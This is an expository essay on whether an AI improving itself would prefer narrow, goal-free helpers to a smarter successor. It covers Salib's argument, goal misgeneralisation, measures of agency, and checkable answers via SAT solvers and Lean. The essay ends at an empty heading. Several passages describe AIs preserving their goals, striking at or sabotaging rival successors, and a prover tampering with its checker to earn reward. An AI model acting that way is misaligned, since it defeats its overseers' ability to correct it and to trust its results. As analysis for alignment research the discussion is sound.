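# Narrow, non-agentic helpers as an alternative to a smarter successor AI

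## Why an AI might prefer helpers to a smarter successor

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system produces a more capable AI system, which then produces an even more capable one. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an early version of the idea in 1965, and it is a large part of most accounts of how humans could lose control of AI. In those accounts, each new system is usually a separate AI with its own goals, which replaces its maker or works alongside it.

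An AI could also become more capable without building a successor. It could build specialised systems that have no goals of their own and use them in its projects to prove theorems, search for good designs or forecast events. People face the same choice when they decide what sort of AI to develop, and some hope to get the benefits of AI from tools alone.

The *builder* here is the AI deciding how to become more capable. A *successor* is a more capable AI with its own goals that acts in the builder's place or alongside it. A *helper* is a system that does one kind of cognitive work for the builder, and its maker intends it to have no goals about the world.

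### Capability and the keeping of goals

Certain intermediate steps help with nearly every final goal. A system that makes paper clips and a system that looks for cures would both do better with more money and computers, and neither would get far if somebody switched it off. Writers on AI risk call this *instrumental convergence*. The steps they usually list include self-preservation and acquiring power and resources, and greater intelligence belongs on the list for the same reason. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that whatever you are after, being smarter will probably get you more of it.

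An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to reach goals, also has reason to keep its current goals. *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (KvmanThinking, 2025), a question on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains why using a utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome by how much the agent favours it. Suppose some change would replace the agent's utility function U with V. The agent would then pick actions that score well on V, many of which score poorly on U. Because the agent judges the change by U, it counts the change as a loss. Given a fixed set of options, the option with the highest expected V can score at most as well on expected U as the option chosen to maximise expected U. Similarly, a parent would refuse a pill that made her cleverer but indifferent to her children, because she cares about them when she makes the choice.

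An AI that buys a faster computer gains speed and seems to keep its goals. If it trains a successor instead, the training process gives the new system its goals as well as its abilities, and those goals may differ from the builder's. If they do, the successor's extra ability makes matters worse for the builder, because the successor will be better at getting what it wants, including when both want the same metal or electricity.

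### Salib's argument

Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, used this conflict to argue against the usual forecasts of self-improvement. He made the argument in a working paper, *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2023), and in an article of the same title for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security (Salib, 2024).

He starts from the standard argument for why humans should fear an AI more capable than themselves. Aligning an AI, which means getting it to pursue the goals its maker intends, is hard. Any level of capability can go with any goal, a claim known as the *orthogonality thesis*. And nearly every goal gives a capable AI reason to protect itself and gather resources, even if this harms others. None of this depends on the maker being human, so an AI that makes a more capable AI has the same grounds for fear.

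Salib illustrates this by extending the field's best-known parable, in which a factory owner tells a powerful AI to make as many paper clips as possible. The AI hollows out the planet for its minerals and is about to extract the iron from the owner's blood. In Salib's sequel, the paper clip AI creates a more powerful AI to collect the world's steel. When the steel AI begins to take apart the hardware that the paper clip AI runs on, the paper clip AI recognises its mistake and tries to disable it. By then the steel AI has acquired the subgoal of self-preservation, and it destroys its maker. Salib adds that talk of what an AI wants or fears can be read as metaphor throughout, because the argument depends only on the claim that a system able to carry out complex plans towards a goal will act as if it had wants and fears.

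### Why copying the objective function does not copy the goals

The steel AI is an easy case because the builder gave it a different goal. An obvious remedy is to give the successor the builder's own goal. This seems easier for an AI than for people, who find it hard to say what they care about. Human programmers wrote the builder's *objective function*, the formula that scores its performance in training, and the builder may be able to copy that formula into the successor.

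Giving a successor a copy of the builder's reward formula can fail because of how the formula assigns credit. A system usually has to be rewarded for its own actions to learn anything; it would learn very little from a reward for every paper clip made anywhere in the world. But a successor with its own copy of the formula then earns credit only for its own paper clips, and it does best by eliminating the builder as a rival for resources. The builder could avoid this by tying both systems to a single score, stored as one shared value in memory, so that neither gains unless the other does.

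A larger problem is that a builder AI and its successor may end up with different goals even if they are trained on the same objective function. A system may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied reward during training, a failure that researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Suppose, in Salib's example, that the builder earned its reward by bending metal into paper clips. It may have come to value bending metal for its own sake, although paper clips can also be plastic. It then trains a successor on the same objective function, and the successor discovers that casting is more efficient, is rewarded for it, and learns to value casting. The successor scores better on the objective function, but the builder would see it as a disaster because it will cast metal that the builder wants to bend. The builder would have reason to stop the successor, and the successor, foreseeing this,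 would have reason to strike first.

Salib has two pieces of evidence that this happens outside thought experiments. The first is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, yet people care about food and sex for their own sake, even after learning of Darwin's theory. Few would give up the goal of not starving in return for a guarantee that their descendants would be 20 per cent more fertile. The second is an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI in a virtual environment where it earned reward only by opening locked chests, each of which used up one key. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key helped the AI earn more reward. When the researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. A learned goal can therefore produce the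 same behaviour as the rewarded one until circumstances change. However, the experiment does not show how often this would happen to a builder that knew of the problem and tested its successor for it.

Salib expects AIs, by default, to pursue goals that correlate with reward rather than reward itself. Many goals correlate with any given reward, so a system will probably earn its first rewards by pursuing one of them, and later training builds on that start. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. Someone deciding what to do in the morning gets further by thinking about food than about the number of their descendants. Developers also tend to discard systems that pursue the reward signal directly, because that looks like cheating.

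Instead of using the formula, the builder could try to copy its learned goals directly, but it would have to find them first. In systems produced by present-day machine learning, those goals are spread across billions of numerical parameters, and reading them out is one of the main hurdles for human alignment researchers too. The builder could copy its goals without reading them by making an exact duplicate of itself. But if its goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, each duplicate's goal will be to maximise the metal that the duplicate bends, which makes the duplicate a competitor. Salib thinks such self-referring goals are likely because training rewards a system for its own actions.

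It also doesn't help for the builder to retrain itself instead of making a separate system. Salib posted a short version of his paper on the AI Alignment Forum, and he told readers there that keeping a backup wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI whose goals had changed would want to preserve its new goals, not go back to the old ones. He treats only better hardware as a fairly safe improvement, and even there he suspects that a mind running at very high speed might develop different priorities.

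### How much caution the argument supports

Salib ranks three abilities by difficulty. Seeing the danger in a smarter AI is the easiest, since ordinary filmgoers can do it. Improving AI beyond the state of the art is harder, and aligning the improved AI is harder still. If the abilities arrive in that order, an AI at roughly human level will recognize the danger before it knows how to proceed safely. Salib therefore expects progress to level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". That is a large qualification, because the forecast offers little guidance if people keep making the decisions. On Lawfare's podcast, he made the more modest claim that the danger of recursive self-improvement would be "somewhat lower" than in the standard story if AIs grasp the risk first.

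A forum post that makes the same case in two paragraphs, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, goes further. It holds that a capable agent should not improve itself unless it can guarantee that the improved version shares its goals. That asks too much. An agent that weighs outcomes can do without a guarantee if the prize is big enough. Let B stand for what the builder expects to achieve if it stays as it is, S for what it can expect from a successor that shares its goals, and M for what it can expect from one that does not. If p is the probability that the successor shares its goals, building one pays when

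p × S + (1 − p) × M > B, or equivalently p > (B − M) / (S − M).

If, for illustration, B is 10, S is 100 and M is 0, the builder should gamble on a successor whenever the chance that it shares the builder's goals exceeds 10 per cent. So the difficulty of alignment does not by itself keep a builder from making a successor. The decision also depends heavily on how well the builder can do without one.

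### Fingers, calculators and search engines

One reader of the forum version objected that self-improvement need not mean designing a new AI and putting it in charge. An AI could acquire a better model of the world, run more copies of itself or build better processors. It could also "train lots of narrow AI to act as fingers", where *narrow* means competent in a limited range of tasks. The commenter expected an AI to find many such methods and use them to get well above human level without risking a catastrophe.

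Another commenter argued from the case of a human mind uploaded to a computer. Such a person would be comfortable with faster processors and more memory, but hesitant about changes to the core algorithms of thought. They could still get a long way with additions, such as a calculator or a search engine grafted onto the brain. The commenter added that small, safe additions would give the person experience of self-modification and make them smart enough to prove that some deeper changes were safe. If so, an AI that starts with helpers may eventually rebuild itself.

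petersalib conceded a good deal. He agreed that some kinds of improvement carry less risk of misalignment, though he thought it hard to be certain which. He proposed that the self-improvement at issue is the kind that could plausibly lead to unplanned changes in an AI's goals, and he doubted that a slightly faster processor would qualify. Against the objection about fingers he made two points. The safer routes are less likely than the aggressive ones to transform what an AI can do. And they are not the changes that people usually worry about when humans build AI, so that for the changes that do cause worry, an AI and a human are still in the same position. He closed by allowing that he might be missing something.

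The definition makes his thesis easier to defend but narrows it. If self-improvement means improvement that endangers the builder's goals, a sensible builder will be wary of it, but we can't infer from this how capable the builder can become by other means. His argument therefore depends on the claim that other means would bring smaller gains, and he offered no evidence for it. Whether humans and AIs face the same choice is a separate question that also depends partly on what helpers can do.

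Salib's Lawfare paper discusses narrow systems in two footnotes, and neither is reassuring. In one, he grants that humans might use narrow AI systems, with no awareness of their own situation, to improve AI. He calls this a serious danger but leaves it outside his argument, because a system without even a basic model of its own goals could not set out to improve itself to achieve them. In the other, he discusses an economic model by Joshua Gans in which an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower AIs that specialise in accumulating power. Salib regards this assumption as contestable. Still, an AI that only accumulates power is narrow and would alarm any builder. A limited range of tasks is therefore not enough to make helpers safe for the AI that builds them, because they must also lack goals that could set them against it.

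### The argument in four premises

The case for helpers goes like this:

1. A smarter successor puts the builder's goals at risk.
2. Systems can do hard cognitive work without having goals about the world.
3. The builder can make such systems and safely rely on their answers.
4. Directed by the builder, they supply most of what a successor would.

If all four premises hold, a builder has good reason to get extra capability from helpers instead of a successor. In the earlier example, if helpers raise what the builder can achieve on its own from 10 to 60, while a successor would still bring 100 if it shares the builder's goals and nothing if it doesn't, the builder should want better than 60 per cent odds of shared goals before making one. Without helpers, the threshold was 10 per cent. If helpers raise the builder's own figure only to 15, the threshold rises only to 15 per cent, and a builder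 with mediocre odds will still gamble on a successor, however well its helpers behave. Wrong answers from helpers also reduce what the builder can achieve, so if premise 3 fails, premise 4 can fail too.

Several critics of premise 1 replied in the thread that KvmanThinking started. A commenter called faul_sname asked readers to imagine 100 AI agents, 99 of which refuse to build a more capable successor because it would probably not advance their goals, while the hundredth builds it because it does not care or judges wrongly. Faul_sname added that the AI agents of 2025, language models that run software tools in a loop to complete a task, show no sign of the expected caution. An agent asked to speed up code for graphics processors will merge operations and write tests, but it is very unlikely to consider whether the code will help train a future rival, or to plot to sabotage that rival if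 so. Josh Snider accepted that an AI would find it hard to make a more powerful AI with exactly its own values, but he expected AI companies to have their systems work on self-improvement anyway. He thought this had in some ways begun, since earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT helped create the later ones.

More basically, Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why anyone should be so confident that a system able to improve itself or build a successor will behave as though it had a utility function that it strongly protects. Charlie Steiner at first replied to KvmanThinking that goals which shift with context do not preserve themselves in the way described. He partly retracted this but maintained that the question stands, because the inconsistencies of people and language models do not come from an odd but stable utility function. He did expect a system that keeps modifying itself to eventually settle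 on goals that it protects, even if it began without any such goals.

Snider and faul_sname question how much a cautious builder's reasons would affect events, since a careless AI or an ambitious company may act first, but this does not refute the reasons themselves. Hatfield-Dodds's doubt is more serious, because a system without lasting goals has nothing that a successor could endanger. The case for helpers therefore applies only to a builder that has lasting goals, sees the risk to them and is free to choose. If such a builder exists and premise 1 holds, it needs something that can do hard thinking for it but has no goals of its own.

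## What makes a helper narrow and what makes it non-agentic

"Narrow" and "non-agentic" describe different things, though descriptions of safe AI often use them together. A builder that treats them as the same may check its helpers for the wrong property. It helps to separate five properties: the range of tasks a system can do, its strength at those tasks, its means of acting, its goal-directedness and its persistence over time. Chess programs can illustrate all five because programmers can change any one of them without changing the others.

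A program's range, strength, means of acting and memory can vary separately. For example, a program might play chess at a beginner's level and do nothing else. Teaching it draughts and Go to the same standard would widen its range without making it stronger. A better search method might let it beat every human at chess without adding a new task. It could print its moves on a screen or control a robot arm that moves the pieces, using the same calculation either way. It could clear its memory after every move, or play a postal tournament for months and keep notes on each opponent.

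This program, which searches for winning moves, differs only in goal-directedness from one that predicts which move a human player of the same standard would make. Both take a board position and output a move, and they may win equally often. If the rules changed so that whoever gives checkmate loses, the searching program would avoid giving checkmate once the programmers entered the new rule. A predictor that learned from games under the old rules would still output moves that lead to checkmate.

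A narrow system may be weak or strong within its limited range. A *goal-directed* system chooses its outputs for their effects on the world, and when circumstances change, it changes its outputs to reach the same effects. An *agentic* system is, to some degree, goal-directed, intelligent and able to act. Usage varies, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use "agency" for goal-directedness alone in *Agency from a causal perspective*.

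Persistence can mean running for a long time or continuing to pursue a goal despite obstacles. A thermostat may run for twenty years, but if someone leaves a window open, it can only keep the heater on. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), which tries to describe agency independently of intelligence, uses *goal persistence* for the second kind, in which the system also changes its strategy when the first attempt fails. A builder has more to fear from this kind of persistence than from a long running time. The paper's other two dimensions of agency are holding the same preferences across different tasks and proceeding without asking a human for clarification.

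### Where three accounts draw the line

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which worked on giving advanced AI friendly goals. One of his complaints, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute ignored the difference between tools and agents. In his description, both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows its user the calculation, including what A would probably cause and which other actions score well, whereas an agent carries out A.

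Karnofsky's main example is Google Maps, which he called far more intelligent than himself at planning routes. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and shows the highest-scoring one, and a user who dislikes that route can change the settings. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong route first. But nothing in its instructions would lead it to trick the user, because it is told to score routes and display the best one, not to choose a display that maximises something. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that such a program wants something.

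Karnofsky therefore distinguishes tools from agents by whether the system carries out what its search finds, so the same search can serve either one. IBM's Watson answered questions as an agent on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its best candidate answers with a score for each. Whether a system is a tool in this sense depends on how someone has set it up, and one reader pointed out that people can convert a tool into an agent fairly easily.

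Another reader noticed a subtler problem, which is that a program predicting the consequences of A could suppose either that people carry out A or that the program outputs A. Under the first supposition, a route planner estimates how long the drive would take. Under the second, it must also predict how drivers will react to what they see, and it might rank a slower route first because they are more likely to follow it. The planner still only displays its answer, but it chooses what to display based on how people will respond.

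Karnofsky also quoted an argument by Yudkowsky that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide what knowledge to acquire and how to find a good answer among all the possible ones. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software already runs powerful searches in tool mode. The two claims are compatible. A search needs a standard for judging answers and a way to choose what to compute next, but neither has to concern anything beyond the computation.

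*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) identifies a narrow, non-agentic helper by its task. It describes a *service* as delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". One example is translation, in which a system takes in one text, returns another and then stops. Deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry could improve its translations, so a system with a narrow task may still have very broad knowledge. If its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use all its computation to apply that knowledge to the text, because acquiring resources or protecting itself would only make it a worse translator.

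Unlike Karnofsky's tool, a service may act, but its job must end. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* entry, which explains Drexler's term, counts even reinforcement learning agents as services, as long as they work in separate episodes. A system that only gives advice, but shapes all of it to increase a company's power over the next century, would meet Karnofsky's definition of a tool but not Drexler's definition of a service. Drexler argues more broadly that many services together could supply general intelligence.

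*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives a third account, in which agency has three pillars. It was published in 2026 by LawZero, a research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. *Affordances* are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the environment to others and to favour behaviour that fits those preferences. *Intelligence* is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge. Each comes in degrees, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. Removing any one pillar should reduce the danger substantially, and LawZero hopes to build a predictor that is strong in intelligence and weak in the other two.

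LawZero uses the word "preference" for a fixed bias in a system's answers as well as for an attempt to bring something about. Fornasiere and colleagues consider a classifier, a program that assigns cases to categories. On their account, it has no preference if its training rewards it only for giving high probability to what it observes, but it has one if its developers give one category double weight. Suppose that 40 per cent of some group of scans show a tumour. Under the ordinary rule, the classifier's best answer for a scan from that group is 40 per cent. With double weight on tumours, the best answer becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 per cent. The classifier is now biased towards reporting a tumour, but the bias would be the same whatever doctors did with its answers.

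### The objection that everything maximises something

A sceptic could reply that no helper lacks goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its behaviour is optimal for a utility function that awards 1 point when the creature does whatever it in fact does. Karnofsky had conceded that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps' actions, as to any set of actions.

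The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this observation to challenge a common argument for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. The argument is that a very capable AI will make consistent choices, that consistent choices amount to maximising expected utility, and that an AI that does this is pursuing goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* states Shah's answer as two premises: all behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The twitching creature's utility function is just a list of its twitches, so nobody could use it to predict the next twitch.

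The commenter accepts Shah's logic but thinks he misses a link between consistent preferences and goal-directed behaviour. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a blog post on the dispute, concludes that Shah is broadly correct but that the matter is more complicated than he made it look. For helpers, Shah's point removes the sceptic's objection, but it also means that anyone who claims a system has or lacks a goal has to predict something about its behaviour that a record of its past actions does not already contain.

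### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to its left or its right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time.

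1. The observer picks a decision (which way the mouse goes) and an outcome (whether it gets the cheese), and writes down a possible goal as a utility function on the outcome. Here the mouse gets +1 for the cheese and −1 otherwise.

2. The observer works out how a cheese-seeker would behave at every level of competence. For each level, the model is the most random behaviour that achieves that average utility, so that it assumes nothing beyond the goal. In this case the probability of going towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The number β stands for competence: at 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection.

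3. The observer finds the β that best predicts the actual mouse. With β = ln 2 the formula gives 2 / (2 + 0.5), which is 0.8.

4. The observer scores the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, and subtracts the score for pure guessing. The prediction scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG.

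A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because the measure reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse succeeded or failed by accident.

A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, is perfectly predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time. Assuming any level of cheese-seeking predicts its moves no better than a coin toss, so its goal-directedness score for cheese is 0. The score rises to 0.69 if the utility function rewards going left instead, but only because the function now rewards the behaviour itself. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by measuring goal-directedness towards outcomes that exclude the system's own actions. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

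When the observer doesn't know the goal, the measure takes the highest score over a class of possible utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for anything its decisions cannot affect. They further prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week, so an observer doesn't need to look far into the future for evidence of a long-term goal.

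The measure has serious practical limits. The researchers tested it only on small simulated worlds, and calculating it may be intractable for large systems. Scores depend heavily on the choice of outcomes, so a system that pursues something nobody thought to measure can look harmless. They also cover only behaviour in the circumstances the observer samples.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It identifies conceptual and technical problems in the definition of MEG and difficulties in attempts to locate goals inside a system. A builder could accept much of this and still find MEG useful for checking whether a helper is steering particular things, such as the builder's metal or power supply, because the builder can choose those as the outcomes to measure. The main difficulty is that the helper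 may be steering an outcome the builder didn't list.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that fits a pipe perfectly blocks the water, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

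Their mouse stands on ice with a square on either side. It slides in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore yields cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. An experimenter then cuts the chance that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, which makes left the better choice, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. A mouse that is after the cheese starts going left, while one that simply turns right keeps doing so.

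A further experiment tests whether the mouse values its position as an end or only as a means. The experimenter makes the chance of finding cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, and varies how slippery the ice is. If the mouse no longer adjusts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. A builder could use the same method to learn whether a helper values computer time for its own sake or only as a way to produce answers.

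### Five hard cases

The two formal approaches give different results for a thermostat. In normal use, the hypothesis that it is keeping the room at 20 degrees predicts its switching very well, which should give it a high MEG. But if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would switch the cooler on in a cold room and make the room colder, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have wired it differently had they known about the swap. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. On LawZero's scale, a thermostat has so little intelligence that it is barely agentic either way.

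One contributor to *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a LessWrong discussion, grants that Google Maps has the prosaic goal of arranging pixels on a screen to show the shortest route, but calls it "hugely 'indifferent'" between states of the world that differ in any other way. The planner stays indifferent if its developers improve it by comparing its routes with a map. But if they adjust it according to how soon drivers get home, the planner and its developers together respond to what drivers do, and the planner could come to exaggerate a delay because this keeps traffic off a crowded road.

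A chess engine can be both goal-directed and a tool, because its goal concerns only the board. Fornasiere and colleagues call a chess engine goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and Karnofsky lists the engine Rybka among his tools. The engine's moves would change if the rules did, but not if winning were about to bankrupt its owner, because its model of the world contains only positions and legal moves. For the same reason, it can't prefer to stay plugged in. A deeper search finds better moves within the same set of positions, so it doesn't give the engine that preference either. This reasoning would not apply to an engine that could model the room, act on it and get credit for a win however it came about.

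Developers might train a theorem prover with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a checking program accepts its proof. Kenton and colleagues would usually classify the training process as an agent but not the finished prover, because a system that has stopped learning won't adapt when its actions begin to have different effects. Drexler likewise separates learning algorithms from the systems they produce. This is less reassuring if the prover can read about its circumstances and adjust to them without further training, as language models can.

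Fornasiere and colleagues are warier. They say reinforcement learning can easily make a language model goal-directed. Whether it does depends largely on what the reward covers. If the prover can only submit proofs to a sound checker, the reward depends only on mathematics. But if it can also run commands on the checker's computer, it may earn the same reward by tampering with the checker, so its task includes part of the physical world. Even with a sound checker, training may give the prover a goal that was only correlated with the reward, as happened with the AI that kept collecting more keys than it needed. So we can't tell from the prover's task alone whether it has goals about the world.

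A language model can predict what a schemer would write, where a schemer is someone who pretends to cooperate while pursuing a hidden aim. Suppose the model is continuing a letter from a prisoner to a guard. A bribe is a likely next line if the text so far mentions the guard's debts, and an appeal to conscience is likely if it mentions his piety. The imaginary prisoner behaves as an agent, because he adapts the letter to circumstances to reach the same end. The model can predict this only because it has learned how people with goals write. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* attributes part of the goal-directedness of language models to this learning.

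The model need not share the prisoner's aim. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a model of the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, though it often behaves like an agent when someone samples text from it in a setting that supplies a goal. A pure predictor would give the bribe the same probability whether or not anyone was going to deliver the letter. If it gives a probability of 0.7 that a schemer would offer a bribe, the builder learns something about schemers. But sampling a letter and sending it to a real guard puts the schemer's plan into action, even though the predictor does not have the goal of freeing the prisoner.

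### The kind of goal a helper must lack

A useful helper must have some preferences. A solver has to rank some answers above others, and a chess engine indifferent to winning would be useless. Limiting a helper to displaying its answers instead of acting on them is not enough to make it non-agentic, because a planner can choose what to display in order to influence people.

The builder needs a helper with no preferences about the world outside its task. Such a helper can use any fact relevant to the question, as a good translator does. But it would give the same answer even if it knew that the answer would also have some effect elsewhere, such as bringing it more computers, saving it from deletion, or causing the builder to lose its factory. This condition protects the builder only if the task is bounded in something like Drexler's sense. An AI whose task is to accumulate power could meet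 the condition without being any safer, because hardly anything lies outside that task.

Chess engines meet the condition and outplay every human, so premise 2 is true of at least some hard cognitive work. For the rest of the builder's work, the premise requires helpers that answer bounded questions equally well and have no preferences about the effects their answers have outside those questions.

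## Solvers and theorem provers whose answers can be checked

Premise 3 says that the builder can make helpers and safely rely on their answers. It is easiest to defend for a *checkable answer*, one that the builder can easily confirm is correct without trusting whatever produced it. If a convicted burglar tells you the combination of your own locked safe, you can try it, and if the door opens, you know the combination is right without having to trust him. Many problems in mathematics and engineering also have answers that are much easier to test than to find.

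### Finding an answer and checking it

The standard example is *satisfiability*, or SAT. A solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and must find values that make the formula true. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses with three *literals* each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. One clause might be "A is true, or F is false, or K is true". The formula is true when every clause has at least one true literal. Engineers put many practical problems into this form, including timetables and tests of chip designs.

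Suppose a formula has 300 variables and 1,280 clauses, each with three literals. There are 2^300 possible assignments, or about 2 × 10^90, and guessing won't find one that works. A random assignment breaks a given clause with probability 1/8, because all three literals have to be false. If the clauses are random too, the chance of satisfying all 1,280 is (7/8)^1280, or about 1 in 10^74. But a builder that receives a proposed solution can check it with at most three lookups per clause, or 3,840 in total, which a patient person could do by hand in a day.

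Real solvers do much better than guessing. They try a value for one variable, work out what it forces elsewhere, and rule out whole groups of assignments at the first contradiction. A good one can handle 300 variables, but the worst-case work still grows steeply as formulas get longer. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which holds that the worst-case time for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October 2026 that their models had refuted it, and OpenAI added that a formal check had confirmed its proof, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*. This has no practical effect for now. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force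 only on formulas with more than 10^10000 variables.

The check doesn't depend on where a solution came from. Even if the solver has bugs or a rival of the builder trained it, 3,840 lookups will still settle whether the assignment works. The builder therefore hardly needs premise 2 for this kind of answer. Even a solver with hostile goals can't pass off a wrong assignment as correct, as long as the builder runs the check on hardware the solver can't reach.

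### When there is no solution

A solver may also report that a formula has no solution. It then has no assignment to show and has to rule out all 2^300 possible assignments. For some formulas, nobody knows a short way to do that.

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the same difficulty in route planning. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long, and anyone with the data could check the length by adding up the distances. To prove that no trip was shorter, researchers had to eliminate every alternative, which took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. But by June 2003 they had already proved that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a user of Helsgaun's route knew that it was at most 69 units too long.

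A proof that a problem has no solution can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to show that any split of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups leaves a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, inside one group. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes. A computer can check a proof like this step by step, given enough time. If a solver reports no solution and gives no proof, the builder cannot tell whether none exists, the solver was too weak to find one, or it found one but did not report it.

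### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians have always checked one another's proofs, but they are slow and sometimes miss mistakes. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. After four years of work, twelve referees said they were 99 per cent sure of it. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, which took from 2003 to 2014 (Xataka, *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*). The result was a *formal proof*, which Hales (2026) defines in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

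Most of the recent AI results use Lean, a *proof assistant* that Leonardo de Moura released in 2015. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematical statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, just as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean checks a proof by checking that the object has the right type, much as an ordinary compiler checks types and rejects a program that multiplies a name by a date.

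People and AI systems work with Lean through the *elaborator*, a large program that accepts shortcuts, runs automated search procedures and translates everything into elementary steps in a minimal language. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks each step against the rules. The search for a proof can involve a SAT solver, a language model or guesswork. The builder has to trust only the kernel, because it rejects the proof if any step is wrong.

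Kernels can have bugs too. In August 2026, de Moura published a post-mortem on one in Lean's kernel. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in July 2024, relied on Lean to check its attempts during training as well as its final answers. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean statements. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each, one step at a time. Whenever Lean accepted an attempt, AlphaProof was trained to make similar steps more likely, using the reinforcement learning method from DeepMind's chess and Go program, AlphaZero. Mistranslated problems did little harm because AlphaProof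 could still practise proving or disproving them.

People translated the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils, into Lean by hand to avoid translation errors. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems, during which it trained itself on variants of them. An earlier Lean prover from OpenAI, which also learned from its own successful proofs, had solved two problems adapted from the olympiad.

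A kernel can grade any number of attempts, which matters a lot for this kind of training. The mathematician Terence Tao said in June 2025 that nobody could hire enough people to grade long proofs by hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* cites his remark in reporting that an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points on that year's olympiad a month later. The general-purpose model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former medallists graded them. The startup Harmonic instead reported formal proofs, written in Lean, for five of the six problems.

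### Formal proofs of open problems

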